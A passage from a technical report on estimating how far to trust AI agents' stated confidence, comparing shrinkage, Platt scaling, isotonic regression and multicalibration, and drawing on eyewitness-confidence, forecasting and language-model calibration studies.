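| B (75% at both levels) | 0 | never | never |

The smallest figures are rough, since with six answers a band may well be empty. But the table shows that the number of answers needed depends heavily on the agent. When accuracy rises steeply with stated confidence, separate scores help after only a few answers, while an agent like E needs hundreds before splitting them into five bands helps at all.

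### Estimators between a flat score and a free curve

A coordinator can compromise by shrinking each band's accuracy toward the agent's average. It adds m imaginary answers to the band, right at the agent's average rate:

estimate = (m × average + right answers in the band) / (m + answers in the band).

Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time overall and got four out of four answers right in its top confidence band. Its accuracy in that band is 100%, but four answers are too few to trust that figure. With a prior weight of m = 20, the estimate is (15 + 4)/(20 + 4), or 79%. Jøsang and Ismail's score for short records uses the same formula with an average of 50% and a weight of 2.

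The right weight depends on how much the agent's accuracy varies between bands. If the band accuracies follow a Beta distribution around the average, the best weight is f(1 − f)/resolution − 1. A weight of 20 suits an agent whose accuracy in each band is typically about nine percentage points from its average. The best weight would be about 7 for A and about 74 for E. The coordinator doesn't know an agent's resolution beforehand, but it can estimate a typical value from many agents.

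Shrinkage assumes that a band with little data resembles the rest of the agent's record, so its estimate is off when the band really is different. If the same agent gets five out of ten right in its top band, the shrunken estimate is 67%. If its true accuracy there is 50%, the coordinator will keep overrating its most confident answers until it records more failures. Shrinking toward the average of all agents in that band would help if most of them had the same weakness.

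Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters instead. It converts the stated confidence c to log odds, L = log(c/(1 − c)), and estimates

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αL + β))).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the stated confidence is unchanged, and an α below 1 flattens the curve. Agent E, which is right 70% of the time when it states 60% and 80% of the time when it states 95%, gets an α of 0.21 and a β of 0.76. The method's main strength is that it can estimate accuracy at confidence levels E has never used, such as 74% for a stated 80%, because every answer helps to estimate the whole curve.

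Platt scaling assumes that the curve relating stated confidence to accuracy has a fixed, logistic shape. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) warns that the method is unreliable when the true curve isn't logistic or doesn't always move in the same direction. The first agent in this report was right 50, 70 and 76% of the time when it stated confidences of 50, 70 and 95%. The best Platt curve for its 200 answers gives 57, 63 and 77%, so it misses how little the agent's accuracy rises between the top two levels. But the standard errors of the three observed accuracies are about 8, 6 and 4 points, so the record is too short to show that the Platt curve is wrong. The coordinator also has to cap stated confidences of 100%, which have infinite log odds, and the cap affects the fit for agents that often claim certainty.

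Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, so it merges neighbouring confidence levels wherever observed accuracy drops. Suppose an agent gets 6 of 8 right at 70%, 5 of 8 at 85% and 4 of 4 at 99%. The method merges the first two levels into 11 of 16, or 69%. This removes the noise that made accuracy appear to fall, but the top level still scores 100% on the basis of only four answers. The method also fails if true accuracy drops at some point as stated confidence rises, for example because the agent claims certainty mostly when it hasn't checked its work.

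The largest comparison of such methods favours smooth curves. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on models that classify images or rows of data. For yes-or-no predictions, Platt scaling on the log odds and two closely related methods had the best average results. Banding and isotonic regression often made the Brier score worse, although banding scored well on ECE. Platt scaling on the raw probabilities also did poorly, and it cannot leave a well-calibrated model's probabilities unchanged. For the older kinds of tabular model, no correction consistently beat leaving the probabilities alone. The benchmark includes no language models.

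Khan and Misri's tutorial gives a rough idea of how many answers each method needs. They grouped 1,065 questions by type and number of options and fitted a separate correction for each group. Temperature scaling needed 10 answers per group to bring the average calibration error below 65% of its original value, while Platt scaling needed 20, banding 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 answers per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error. Banding and isotonic regression both had zero error on the answers used to fit them, but in one split of the data their errors on other answers were 5.9 and 10.8 points. These figures come from one model and synthetic questions, and the confidence was a computed probability rather than a stated one.

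Fitting one two-parameter curve to several sources doesn't help if they need different corrections. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* reports on more than 24 million interactions with coding assistants. A general Platt curve did not consistently make confidence more useful, but curves fitted to individual users could help when there was enough data. The study measured whether developers accepted the code, which can differ from whether the code was correct.

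### A parallel case: trust by skill

Xia and Wang studied the same trade-off with skills in place of confidence bands. An agent may have only a few results for the skill a task requires, so they let results from other skills count as well. Their estimate of agent i's ability at skill k is

Σ W(k, j) n(i, j) o(i, j) / Σ W(k, j) n(i, j),

where the sums run over all skills j. Here o(i, j) is the agent's average result on skill j, n(i, j) is the number of results behind it, and W(k, j) is the weight of skill j's results in judging skill k. A skill's own results always have weight 1. If all other weights are 0, each skill has a separate score, and if they are all 1, the result is a flat score.

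Suppose an agent succeeded at 2 of 4 payment tasks and 18 of 20 bill-splitting tasks. Its separate score for payments is 50% and its flat score is 83%. If bill-splitting, the related skill, gets a weight of 0.1, the estimate for payments is (2 + 1.8)/(4 + 2), or 63%. This is again shrinkage, with a prior weight of 2, a tenth of the 20 bill-splitting results.

Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills in two related pairs. They measured regret, the average gap in true ability between the best agent for a skill and the agent chosen. When the agents differed strongly and had only one result per skill, borrowing results across skills gave a regret of 0.107, compared with 0.176 for separate skill scores. With more results per skill, the advantage disappeared, and when agents were similar, the flat score was good enough. When skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight made the choices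 slightly worse, but weights based on the observed correlation between skills avoided this.

Conditioning can still be useful where borrowing isn't. For example, separate skill scores are conditional, and they work well without borrowing when agents differ and there is plenty of evidence.

Xia and Wang also propose a test that needs only existing logs. It compares the average results of the best single agent, the best agent for each skill, and the best agent for each task. Conditioning passes if choosing by skill gains at least 3 points over the single agent, choosing by task gains at least 5, and no agent is best at every skill. On 168 AppWorld tasks that 14 agents had each attempted, choosing by skill raised the success rate from 48.8% to 54.2%, and raised a graded score by 4.1 points. Choosing the best agent for each task would have raised the success rate to 79.8%, so choosing by skill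 captured only a small part of the possible gain.

| AppWorld tasks | Results per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain in graded score from choosing by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 6.3 points |
| Standard set, difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 8.9 points |
| Standard set, difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 5.9 points |
| Standard set, all | 24.0 | 0.79 | 4.1 points |
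| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 1.0 point |

Xia and Wang attribute the differences to correlation between skills, since choosing agents by skill gains more when the skills are less correlated. Sampling error could produce much the same pattern. The test picks the best agent for each skill and scores it on the same results, so luck inflates the measured gain, especially in small samples. Small samples also lower the measured correlation. If 14 equally good agents each succeeded half the time, independently of one another, the test would show a gain of about 11 points with 24 results per skill, even though the true gain would be zero. The real agents attempted the same tasks and some were clearly weaker, so luck has a smaller effect. Still, a gain of four or five points needs checking on tasks not used to pick the agents.

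Using evidence from one skill to judge another also creates a security risk, because an agent can build a good record on an easy skill to gain trust for one it has never performed.

Xia and Wang's formula also works with confidence bands in place of skills. The estimate for one band can then use evidence from an agent's other bands, with neighbouring bands presumably getting the most weight. The trade-off between bias and sampling error is the same. The study doesn't cover how real agents' accuracies correlate across bands. They may well correlate strongly, since a capable agent is likely to do better at every confidence level. Borrowing evidence across bands would then be useful, but using the flat score would also lose little information.

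The test needs more changes because stated confidence arrives with the answer. A coordinator knows a task's skill before any agent starts work, so it can send the task to one agent. To use stated confidence, it has to run several agents before choosing between them. Two agents can also be in different confidence bands on the same task, so the coordinator can't simply look up the best agent for a band. It would have to replay past tasks that it had not used for fitting, and compare the selection accuracy of flat scores, single correction factors and curves.

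### Calibration within many groups at once

Skill and confidence can matter together, and so can the kind of question or the length of the answer. The general form of the demand is multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced as a protection against discrimination in predictions about people. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every one of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. For every group g and every score c,

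P(right | score = c, answer belongs to g) ≈ c.

The score is the coordinator's corrected probability. If each agent is a group, the condition requires each agent's answers scored at 80% to be right about 80% of the time. If each skill is also a group, the same must hold for every skill.

Checking scores for each agent and each skill separately can take far less data than checking them for every pair of agent and skill. Twenty agents and ten skills make 30 groups, so with five score levels there are 150 checks instead of 1,000. If 20,000 answers are spread evenly, each agent has 200 at every level and each skill has 400, but each combination of agent, skill and level has only 20. However, the coordinator then has no guarantee about a particular agent's answers on a particular skill.

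The usual algorithm starts from any score and finds the group and level with the largest error, weighted by the number of answers there. It replaces the score for those answers with their observed accuracy and repeats until all remaining errors are small. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied this to language models and found that it overfits, partly because some combinations of group and level contain very few answers. To address this, it corrected scores on larger sets of answers.

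Collina, Lu and colleagues prove in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) that the number of answers needed for a multicalibration error of ε grows as 1/ε³ if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. For ordinary calibration, it grows as 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes eight times the data instead of four. The rate for multicalibration is also 1/ε² when the number of groups is fixed, which better describes a coordinator with a stable list of agents and skills. These rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they aren't enough to calculate how many answers a particular coordinator needs.

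In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) predicted whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were correct. Among its answers on computer security with a score between 70 and 80%, only 50% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The overall figures hid this difference, because the average score of 76.1% was close to the accuracy of 74.7%. Adding groups based on the reasoning to groups based on topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15% on four benchmarks.

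Most of the improvement in that study came from the simpler step of banding without any groups. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this lowered the Brier score from 0.233 for the original scores to 0.137. Adding topic groups lowered it to 0.127, and using both topic and reasoning groups lowered it to 0.112. Across the four benchmarks, banding alone achieved 65 to 86% of the total reduction.

In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) grouped programming problems by complexity, length and programming language. They measured the Brier skill score, which is 0 for a flat score and 1 for perfect prediction. Multicalibration improved it by up to 0.37 over ordinary corrections and up to 1.03 over the models' raw word probabilities. A gain above 1 means the raw probabilities did worse than a flat score.

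Researchers still disagree about whether multicalibration is worth the data it uses. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) cites experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary methods such as isotonic regression sometimes gave better calibration within groups than an explicit multicalibration step. That step uses data that could have gone into training the original predictor. A coordinator can't retrain the agents it hires, but it still has to choose between using its graded answers to cover more groups and using them to get better estimates for fewer.

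Khan and Misri's results show why a few well-chosen groups may be enough. Their model's confidence was 22.5 points above its accuracy on questions with many options and 5.4 points below it on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, leaving an overall ECE of 7.3 points. A single temperature for all questions raised the ECE to 17.3 points, while a separate one for each group lowered it to 3.9. They then had the model answer only when its confidence passed a cut-off meant to keep errors near 10%. With one cut-off on the original confidences, it answered 6.9% of the questions. It answered 46.3% after they corrected the confidences group by group, and 45.4% when they kept the original confidences but set a separate cut-off for each group.

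## Evidence from human witnesses, forecasters and advisers

Courts face a problem much like the coordinator's when a witness picks someone out of a police lineup and says how sure they are, and a jury has to decide how far to rely on the identification. Psychologists began to study the question in earnest in the 1970s. For about two decades they summarized the answer in one number, the correlation between confidence and accuracy. It was usually low, and several American courts concluded that juries should give a witness's confidence little weight. In the 1990s researchers started to measure accuracy separately at each level of confidence, and they reached a much more favourable view of confidence as a guide to accuracy.

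### From one correlation to a curve

In a typical experiment, people watch a film of a staged crime and then see a lineup of six or eight faces. Half of the lineups include the culprit, and all the other faces are fillers, people known to be innocent. The witness picks one face or none and then says how confident they are. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reviews this research. Early studies found correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0 to about 0.2. In 1995, Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 when they counted only witnesses who picked a face, because only those witnesses go on to testify against the person they picked.

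Juslin, Olsson and Winman objected in 1996 that even perfectly calibrated witnesses can produce a low correlation, because it depends on their confidence mix as well as on their accuracy at each level. The Brier decomposition shows why. For a calibrated source, the correlation r satisfies

r² = resolution / uncertainty.

An agent might be right 60% of the time when it states 60% confidence and 90% of the time when it states 90%. If it uses the two levels equally often, the correlation (r) between its stated confidence and whether it is right is 0.35. If it states 60% on nine answers out of ten, r falls to 0.19, although each of its statements is as trustworthy as before.

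Real witnesses show the same contrast. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses had to identify two people, and the correlations between confidence and accuracy were only 0.32 and 0.36. Yet accuracy rose from 26.6% among witnesses who stated 0 to 20% confidence to 84.9% among those who stated 90 to 100%.

By the formula above, a correlation of 0.41 means that a calibrated source's confidence removes about 17% of the uncertainty, as measured by the Brier score. A jury judging one witness needs to know the accuracy at that witness's level of confidence. The low correlation still matters to a coordinator because it makes thousands of choices and so also needs to know the average gain from using confidence, which can be modest even when accuracy rises steeply with confidence.

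### What the 97% figure counts

Mickes (2015), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis*, proposed a further change. If a witness picks a filler, the police already know that the pick is wrong, and it never reaches a jury. Mickes therefore counts only picks of the suspect. At each confidence level,

accuracy = correct suspect picks / (correct suspect picks + incorrect suspect picks).

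Many experiments don't designate an innocent suspect in the lineups without the culprit. For those lineups, Mickes divides the number of wrong picks by the number of faces, which assumes that witnesses were equally likely to pick each face.

Wixted and Wells analyzed 15 experiments in which witnesses rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. When witnesses identified a suspect with 90 to 100% confidence, they were right 97.1% of the time on average, and no experiment fell below 94.2%. When their confidence was 0 to 20%, they were right 63.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

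Much of that 97% comes from not counting filler picks as errors. With the same witness choices in a six-person lineup, Mickes's method would turn an accuracy of 84.9% into about 97%, and one of 26.6% into about 68%. A coordinator has no fillers to expose most of an agent's wrong answers, unless it can run a check, such as testing the code an agent wrote. The ordinary calibration curve, which counts filler picks as errors, is therefore the better comparison. Wixted and Wells still found almost perfect calibration on that measure in the same 15 experiments.

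### Same confidence, different conditions

Mickes also reanalysed an experiment by Palmer and colleagues in which people saw a research assistant for either 5 or 90 seconds and later tried to pick that person out of a lineup. After the longer look, people were better at telling the right face from the wrong ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Highly confident picks were about equally accurate in both groups, but people who had the shorter look were less likely to be very sure. A flat score for each group would have marked down every pick from the 5-second group, including confident picks that deserved as much trust as those from the 90-second group.

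Confidence does not always make up for poor conditions in this way. In another of Mickes's experiments, 500 students saw four faces and later had to recognize one of them, either in a six-person lineup or in a "showup", where the witness sees one face and says yes or no. Students in the showup identified the right face with more than 90% confidence 49% of the time when it was there, and a wrong face with that much confidence 10% of the time when it wasn't. If the right face is there half the time, these identifications are right 83% of the time. In the lineup, suspect picks are right about 90% of the time, even counting all those made with at least 70% confidence. The students did not lower their confidence enough to allow for the worse procedure, so a confidence-accuracy curve from one procedure would mislead anyone who applied it to the other.

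Mickes distinguishes choosing a lineup procedure from judging a single witness's pick. Someone choosing between two procedures should prefer the one that better separates guilty from innocent suspects, even if confident picks are equally reliable under both. The better procedure might yield 300 such picks per thousand witnesses and the other only 150. A juror cannot change the procedure and needs to know how reliable one particular pick is. Similarly, a coordinator deciding which agents to keep should consider how often each gives reliable, confident answers, but to choose between two answers, it needs to know how accurate each agent is at the confidence it stated.

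### The conditions attached, and the dispute over them

Wixted and Wells limit their claim to the first identification in a properly run lineup. They list five conditions:

- The lineup contains only one suspect.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may be absent.
- The officer in charge does not know who the suspect is.
- The witness states a confidence at once.

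High confidence is a weaker sign of accuracy when the lineup is unfair. In an experiment by Colloff and colleagues, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had it, highly confident picks were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 86% when the lineup was fair. It also matters when confidence is recorded. If someone tells a mistaken witness "Good, you identified the suspect", the witness's confidence rises by about one standard deviation, and the witness then remembers having been that sure from the start. The comment has less effect on witnesses who were right, so it also weakens the link between confidence and accuracy.

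The figures also depend on the share of lineups that contain the culprit, which the experiments usually set at half. If only one lineup in ten contained the culprit and witnesses behaved the same way, the 97.1% would fall to about 79%. A study of 348 real lineups in Houston estimated the share at 35%. In those lineups, highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. With five fillers for each suspect, 17 filler picks imply about three picks of innocent suspects, so about 96% of the confident suspect picks were probably right. This estimate assumes that the lineups were fair, which the researchers checked on a sample of 30.

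Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, accept that a witness's confidence at the first identification has some value and that low confidence at that point is a warning sign. They object to the stronger claim that high initial confidence outweighs everything else in a case. In 161 trials of people whom DNA evidence later cleared, the records show early doubt about the identification in only 34 cases, although supporters of the stronger claim had said that the mistaken witnesses were unsure at first. In other cases, the witness had first picked someone else or nobody, or had never seen the culprit's face. Only four of the identification procedures were recorded in full, so nobody knows how sure most of these witnesses were at first.

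Berkowitz and colleagues also note that a witness's memory can go wrong before the first lineup, for instance after seeing the suspect's photograph in a newspaper. *Eyewitness memory is reliable, but the criminal justice system is not* (2022), in the same issue of *Memory*, defends the use of a witness's confidence at the first test. It compares memory with other forensic evidence, such as DNA, whose reliability scientists judge from uncontaminated samples. Testing a witness's memory contaminates it, so only the first properly conducted test can show how reliable it is. This is a fair way to judge memory in general, but it is little help to jurors who cannot tell whether a particular witness's memory was already contaminated.

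Another objection matters more for choosing among agents. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people with weak face recognition were right only about 60% of the time when they stated 100% confidence, while people with excellent face recognition showed a strong link between confidence and accuracy. This difference would remain even if every lineup were perfect, and it is direct evidence for keeping a separate record for each agent. The main eyewitness results are not direct evidence for this, because most of their curves pool many people who each made one identification. Those curves show how often an average witness who states 95% confidence is right, and they can hide large differences between individuals.

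How well witnesses' confidence matches their accuracy also depends on the task. Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses*, found that witnesses were overconfident when they identified voices, and that calibration varied with the difficulty of the task. According to the thesis *Realism of confidence in witness identification of faces and voices*, witnesses were overconfident about voices even when the task was easy. A good record with faces is therefore a poor reason to trust a witness's confidence about voices.

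### One correction for everyone, or one each

Forecasting tournaments offer a closer test of individual corrections because the same people make many predictions. Organizers ask for probabilities of events such as election results, then pool the answers. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) corrected the probabilities with the same kind of curve as Platt scaling and tested whether this improved the pooled forecast.

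| Method | Reduction in Brier score compared with a plain average | Questions on which it beat the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| One shared curve, applied to each forecaster before averaging | 26.7% | 86% |
| A curve for each forecaster, with shrinkage toward the group | 28.2% | 85% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the shared correction, and individual curves added very little. This is a strong argument for using the simpler shared correction when the goal is a good pooled forecast.

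Results from pooled forecasts are weaker evidence about choosing a single answer. Pooling lets one forecaster's excess confidence offset another's caution, so individual differences matter less. Averaging can also create a need for correction even when the forecasters are calibrated. Suppose two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence both give a 70% chance to an event that started at even odds. Their combined evidence supports about 84%, but their average is still 70%. A shared correction curve can close some of that gap.

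Suppose a coordinator corrects every agent's confidence with the same curve, then picks the agent with the highest result. If the curve always rises, the agents stay in the same order and the coordinator makes the same choice as it would without the correction. With rising curves, such a coordinator's choice can change only if the curves differ between agents. Individual curves could therefore matter more for choosing an agent than they did for Turner and colleagues' pooled forecasts, but only if the agents differ in how reliable they are at a given stated confidence.

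### How people treat a confident adviser

People already adjust their trust when a confident source turns out to be wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments on how people judge witnesses who make a mistake. Confident witnesses were more credible until an error came to light. The error then did more damage to a witness's overall credibility if the witness had been confident about it, and a less confident witness could end up seeming more believable than a more confident one. Tenney and colleagues conclude that people infer how well calibrated a source is.

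That reaction makes statistical sense. Suppose a calibrated source is wrong on 5% of the answers it states at 95% confidence, and an overconfident source is wrong on 24% of them. An error at that level is then almost five times as likely to come from the overconfident source. An error stated at 60% is much weaker evidence of overconfidence, because even a calibrated source is wrong on 40% of those answers. However, the people in these experiments lowered their opinion of the witness as a whole. Someone using a reliability curve would mainly lower their trust in the witness's other confident statements, and would trust the cautious ones almost as much as before.

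When people have no record to go by, they tend to take an adviser's confidence at face value. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a supposed AI system, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. They called it "calibrated" when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and "miscalibrated" when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence (seven puzzles). The other five puzzles carried the medium label.

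Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the "calibrated" puzzles and by 2 points on the "miscalibrated" ones, a gain not clearly different from zero. A measure of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice was 0.14 when the advice carried low confidence and 0.46 when it carried high confidence. People also rated high-confidence advice as more useful, at 2.48 on a four-point scale compared with 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

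These results show how strongly a confidence label can sway people, but they don't compare a calibrated adviser with a miscalibrated one. Even a perfectly calibrated agent gets one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence wrong. Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated, so their measure is closer to discrimination than to calibration. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the effect.

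All participants in fact had the same adviser, whose high and low confidence labels matched whether its answers were correct on 8 of 15 puzzles, hardly better than chance. Its overall accuracy score was more useful than its labels. The adviser was right half the time, while people working alone in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time, so most participants would have done well to follow its advice and ignore the labels. A coordinator with a record of the adviser's past answers could have discovered this, but the participants had only the labels.

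### From people to AI agents

Accuracy can usefully be measured at each level of stated confidence for any source, including AI agents, but the results for human witnesses are less safe to apply to them. The near-perfect calibration of witnesses in laboratory studies depends on how people form their confidence. A witness can draw on how strongly a face matches a memory and how quickly the match came to mind. A language model produces its stated confidence as text, and its training can make some figures much more common than others, regardless of how likely the answer is to be right. Random error may flatten the curve of accuracy against confidence for both witnesses and models, but the curves can still differ in shape and level.

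In laboratory studies, witnesses in the same condition also usually see the same film and a similar lineup, so differences in confidence come mostly from the witnesses, not the task. An agent's record mixes easy and hard questions on many topics, so its confidence-accuracy curve may not hold when the tasks change, much as the 97% figure depends on how many lineups contain the culprit.

An agent can answer thousands of questions with known answers, so a coordinator can measure how its accuracy varies with its stated confidence. This is rarely possible for an individual witness, who usually makes only one identification. The coordinator should record the agent's confidence before the agent sees any feedback or another agent's answer. If it sometimes records confidence before and sometimes after, it may combine ratings that deserve different amounts of trust.

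## Tests of how one model's calibration varies with its confidence

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. A coordinator that knew only those two figures would lower every stated confidence by about a tenth. On some of the question sets, that would have made their confidence less accurate, because the models were already underconfident.

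The 11 models, all now old, include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Michael and colleagues class five as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and six as chat models. The questions cover true-or-false trivia, science, reading passages from the SAT, logic puzzles from the LSAT, answers that may contain made-up facts, and a new test called LifeEval.

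### The hard-easy effect

In LifeEval, a model guesses the age at which an American will die, given the person's sex and current age. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculate the real probability from official US life tables, so the score doesn't depend on luck. They can also make a question harder by narrowing the range and changing nothing else.

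When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their true probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s.

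The effect was much weaker in some models than in others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder, on a scale where 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy and 1 means it doesn't fall at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was about 80% and hardly changed as questions got harder. Some models had probably memorized the life tables, since 22% of all responses clearly used specific figures from them. The effect remained in responses that showed no sign of memorization.

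These results group questions by difficulty, not by stated confidence, so they are not points on a reliability curve. An agent that stated 53% on every LifeEval question would be almost perfectly calibrated, because the models' guesses had about a 53% chance of being right overall. Yet it would be overconfident by 43 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by 39 on the easiest. A coordinator therefore can't work out from the hard-easy effect alone how far to trust a stated confidence of 53% or 95%.

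Michael and colleagues also plot accuracy against stated confidence, in ten equal bands plus a separate one for exactly 100%. Accuracy rises strongly with confidence in these plots, but the main plots pool all the reasoning models and all the chat models, so part of the rise could come from differences between models. The LifeEval results for individual models are clearer, with the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaging 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

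### One curve for each agent and workload

A model's calibration can change completely when its tasks change. Claude Sonnet 4 had these results:

| Question set | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that may contain made-up facts | 96% | 52% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 84% |
| Science | 92% | 97% |
| SAT reading passages | 83% | 99% |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 71% | 45% |
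| LifeEval | 50% | 54% |

The model's stated confidence was about 92% on both trivia and science, but it was right 84% of the time on one and 97% on the other. Its average confidence was highest on answers that might contain made-up facts, only about half of which were correct. The prompt told the model that it had written these answers, but it had not. The correction factor would be 0.64 for the logic puzzles and 1.20 for the reading passages, so a factor learned from either would worsen calibration on the other.

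These results show that an agent's reliability curve depends on its workload. If a coordinator learns the curve from science questions and then assigns logic puzzles, using the curve may be worse than making no correction. A single reputation score would also fail, since Sonnet 4's accuracy ranged from 45% to 99%. The results are averages for whole question sets, so they can't show how accuracy changes between confidence bands within a set.

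The workload alone doesn't determine the error either. On the logic puzzles, where Sonnet 4 was 26 points overconfident, o3 stated an average confidence of 82% and was right 97% of the time. A shared correction worked well for pooled human forecasts, but here it would have worsened the calibration of at least one of the two models. The set has only 86 puzzles, but differences this large are not due to chance.

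*GLiDE* (2026) describes a model built for quick decisions. The model's ECE was 2.0 points overall, but 1.8 on language tasks, 3.9 on tools and 7.5 on knowledge. The overall figure is lower than most of the separate ones, perhaps because pooling the tasks cancels errors in opposite directions. Small samples also raise ECE, so some of the difference may be noise. Because ECE ignores the direction of an error, a coordinator can't tell from these figures whether to raise or lower the model's confidence on knowledge tasks.

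### Confidence that hardly varies

Models tend to report round numbers, as people do. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' confidences and 61.1% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave multiples of 5% almost every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 18% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Rounding does little harm in itself, because it changes a confidence by 2.5 points at most. It also groups answers at a few values, which makes the accuracy at each value easier to estimate.

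The problem is bigger when nearly all of those values are close to 100%. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and was right on 57.2%. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than a coin flip. Cacioli reports rates of near-maximum confidence above 90% for other models with three to nine billion parameters when the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

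Confidence bands are useless for an agent that always says it is 95% confident. Its calibration curve has only one point, which is the same as its single reputation score, so the correction factor turns every 95% into that number. Collecting more past answers won't help the coordinator tell which ones to trust.

Training can change this. Cacioli had Gemma answer each of 2,000 other questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence that matched how many of the ten answers were right. The first attempt left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so the training data had almost no examples of low confidence, and the model's AUROC fell to 0.509. When Cacioli put those questions back, the model stated 5% confidence on about half of new questions and 95% on the other half. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second. Two values are enough for a useful reliability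 curve, even if both are 17 to 18 points off. Training also lowered accuracy on the trivia questions to 49.7%. Cacioli tried the successful version only after the planned one had failed, so the result needs repeating.

Larger models' stated confidence can cluster just as tightly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested agents on questions about a collection of financial documents. When the collection held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but its accuracy was 82.9%.

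The same model behaves differently on other tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models guess which of several texts a teenager had written. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged only 62%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, but it had no detectable link to whether the model was right. The correlation was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12) and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), so Gemini tended to be slightly surer when it was wrong. Stated confidence was a much better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct. A curve therefore needs a spread of confidences to be useful, but a spread alone is not enough.

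### What inflates stated confidence

Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points to ECE. These ECE figures are based on the probabilities that the models assign to their answers, but the percentages they stated in words also became less well calibrated.

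Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as something the user had written. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own, though the difference ranged from 1.5 points for the largest model to 35 for another. A coordinator that asks agents to rate one another's answers therefore can't assume that calibration curves measured on the agents' own answers still apply.

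Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside models with seven to eight billion parameters. They found that the models have a fairly good internal signal of whether they will be right, but it is almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. When one of the models solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the two signals pointed in opposite directions, which is a reason to ask for the confidence separately.

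*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence to a small group of components in the middle and later layers of two models with three billion parameters. Adjusting these components cut one model's ECE on a trivia test from 49 points to 11. Both studies suggest that some models contain information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. But the studies cover small open models, and a coordinator that buys answers from a company usually can't access the internals of that company's models.

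### The most accurate model and the best calibrated

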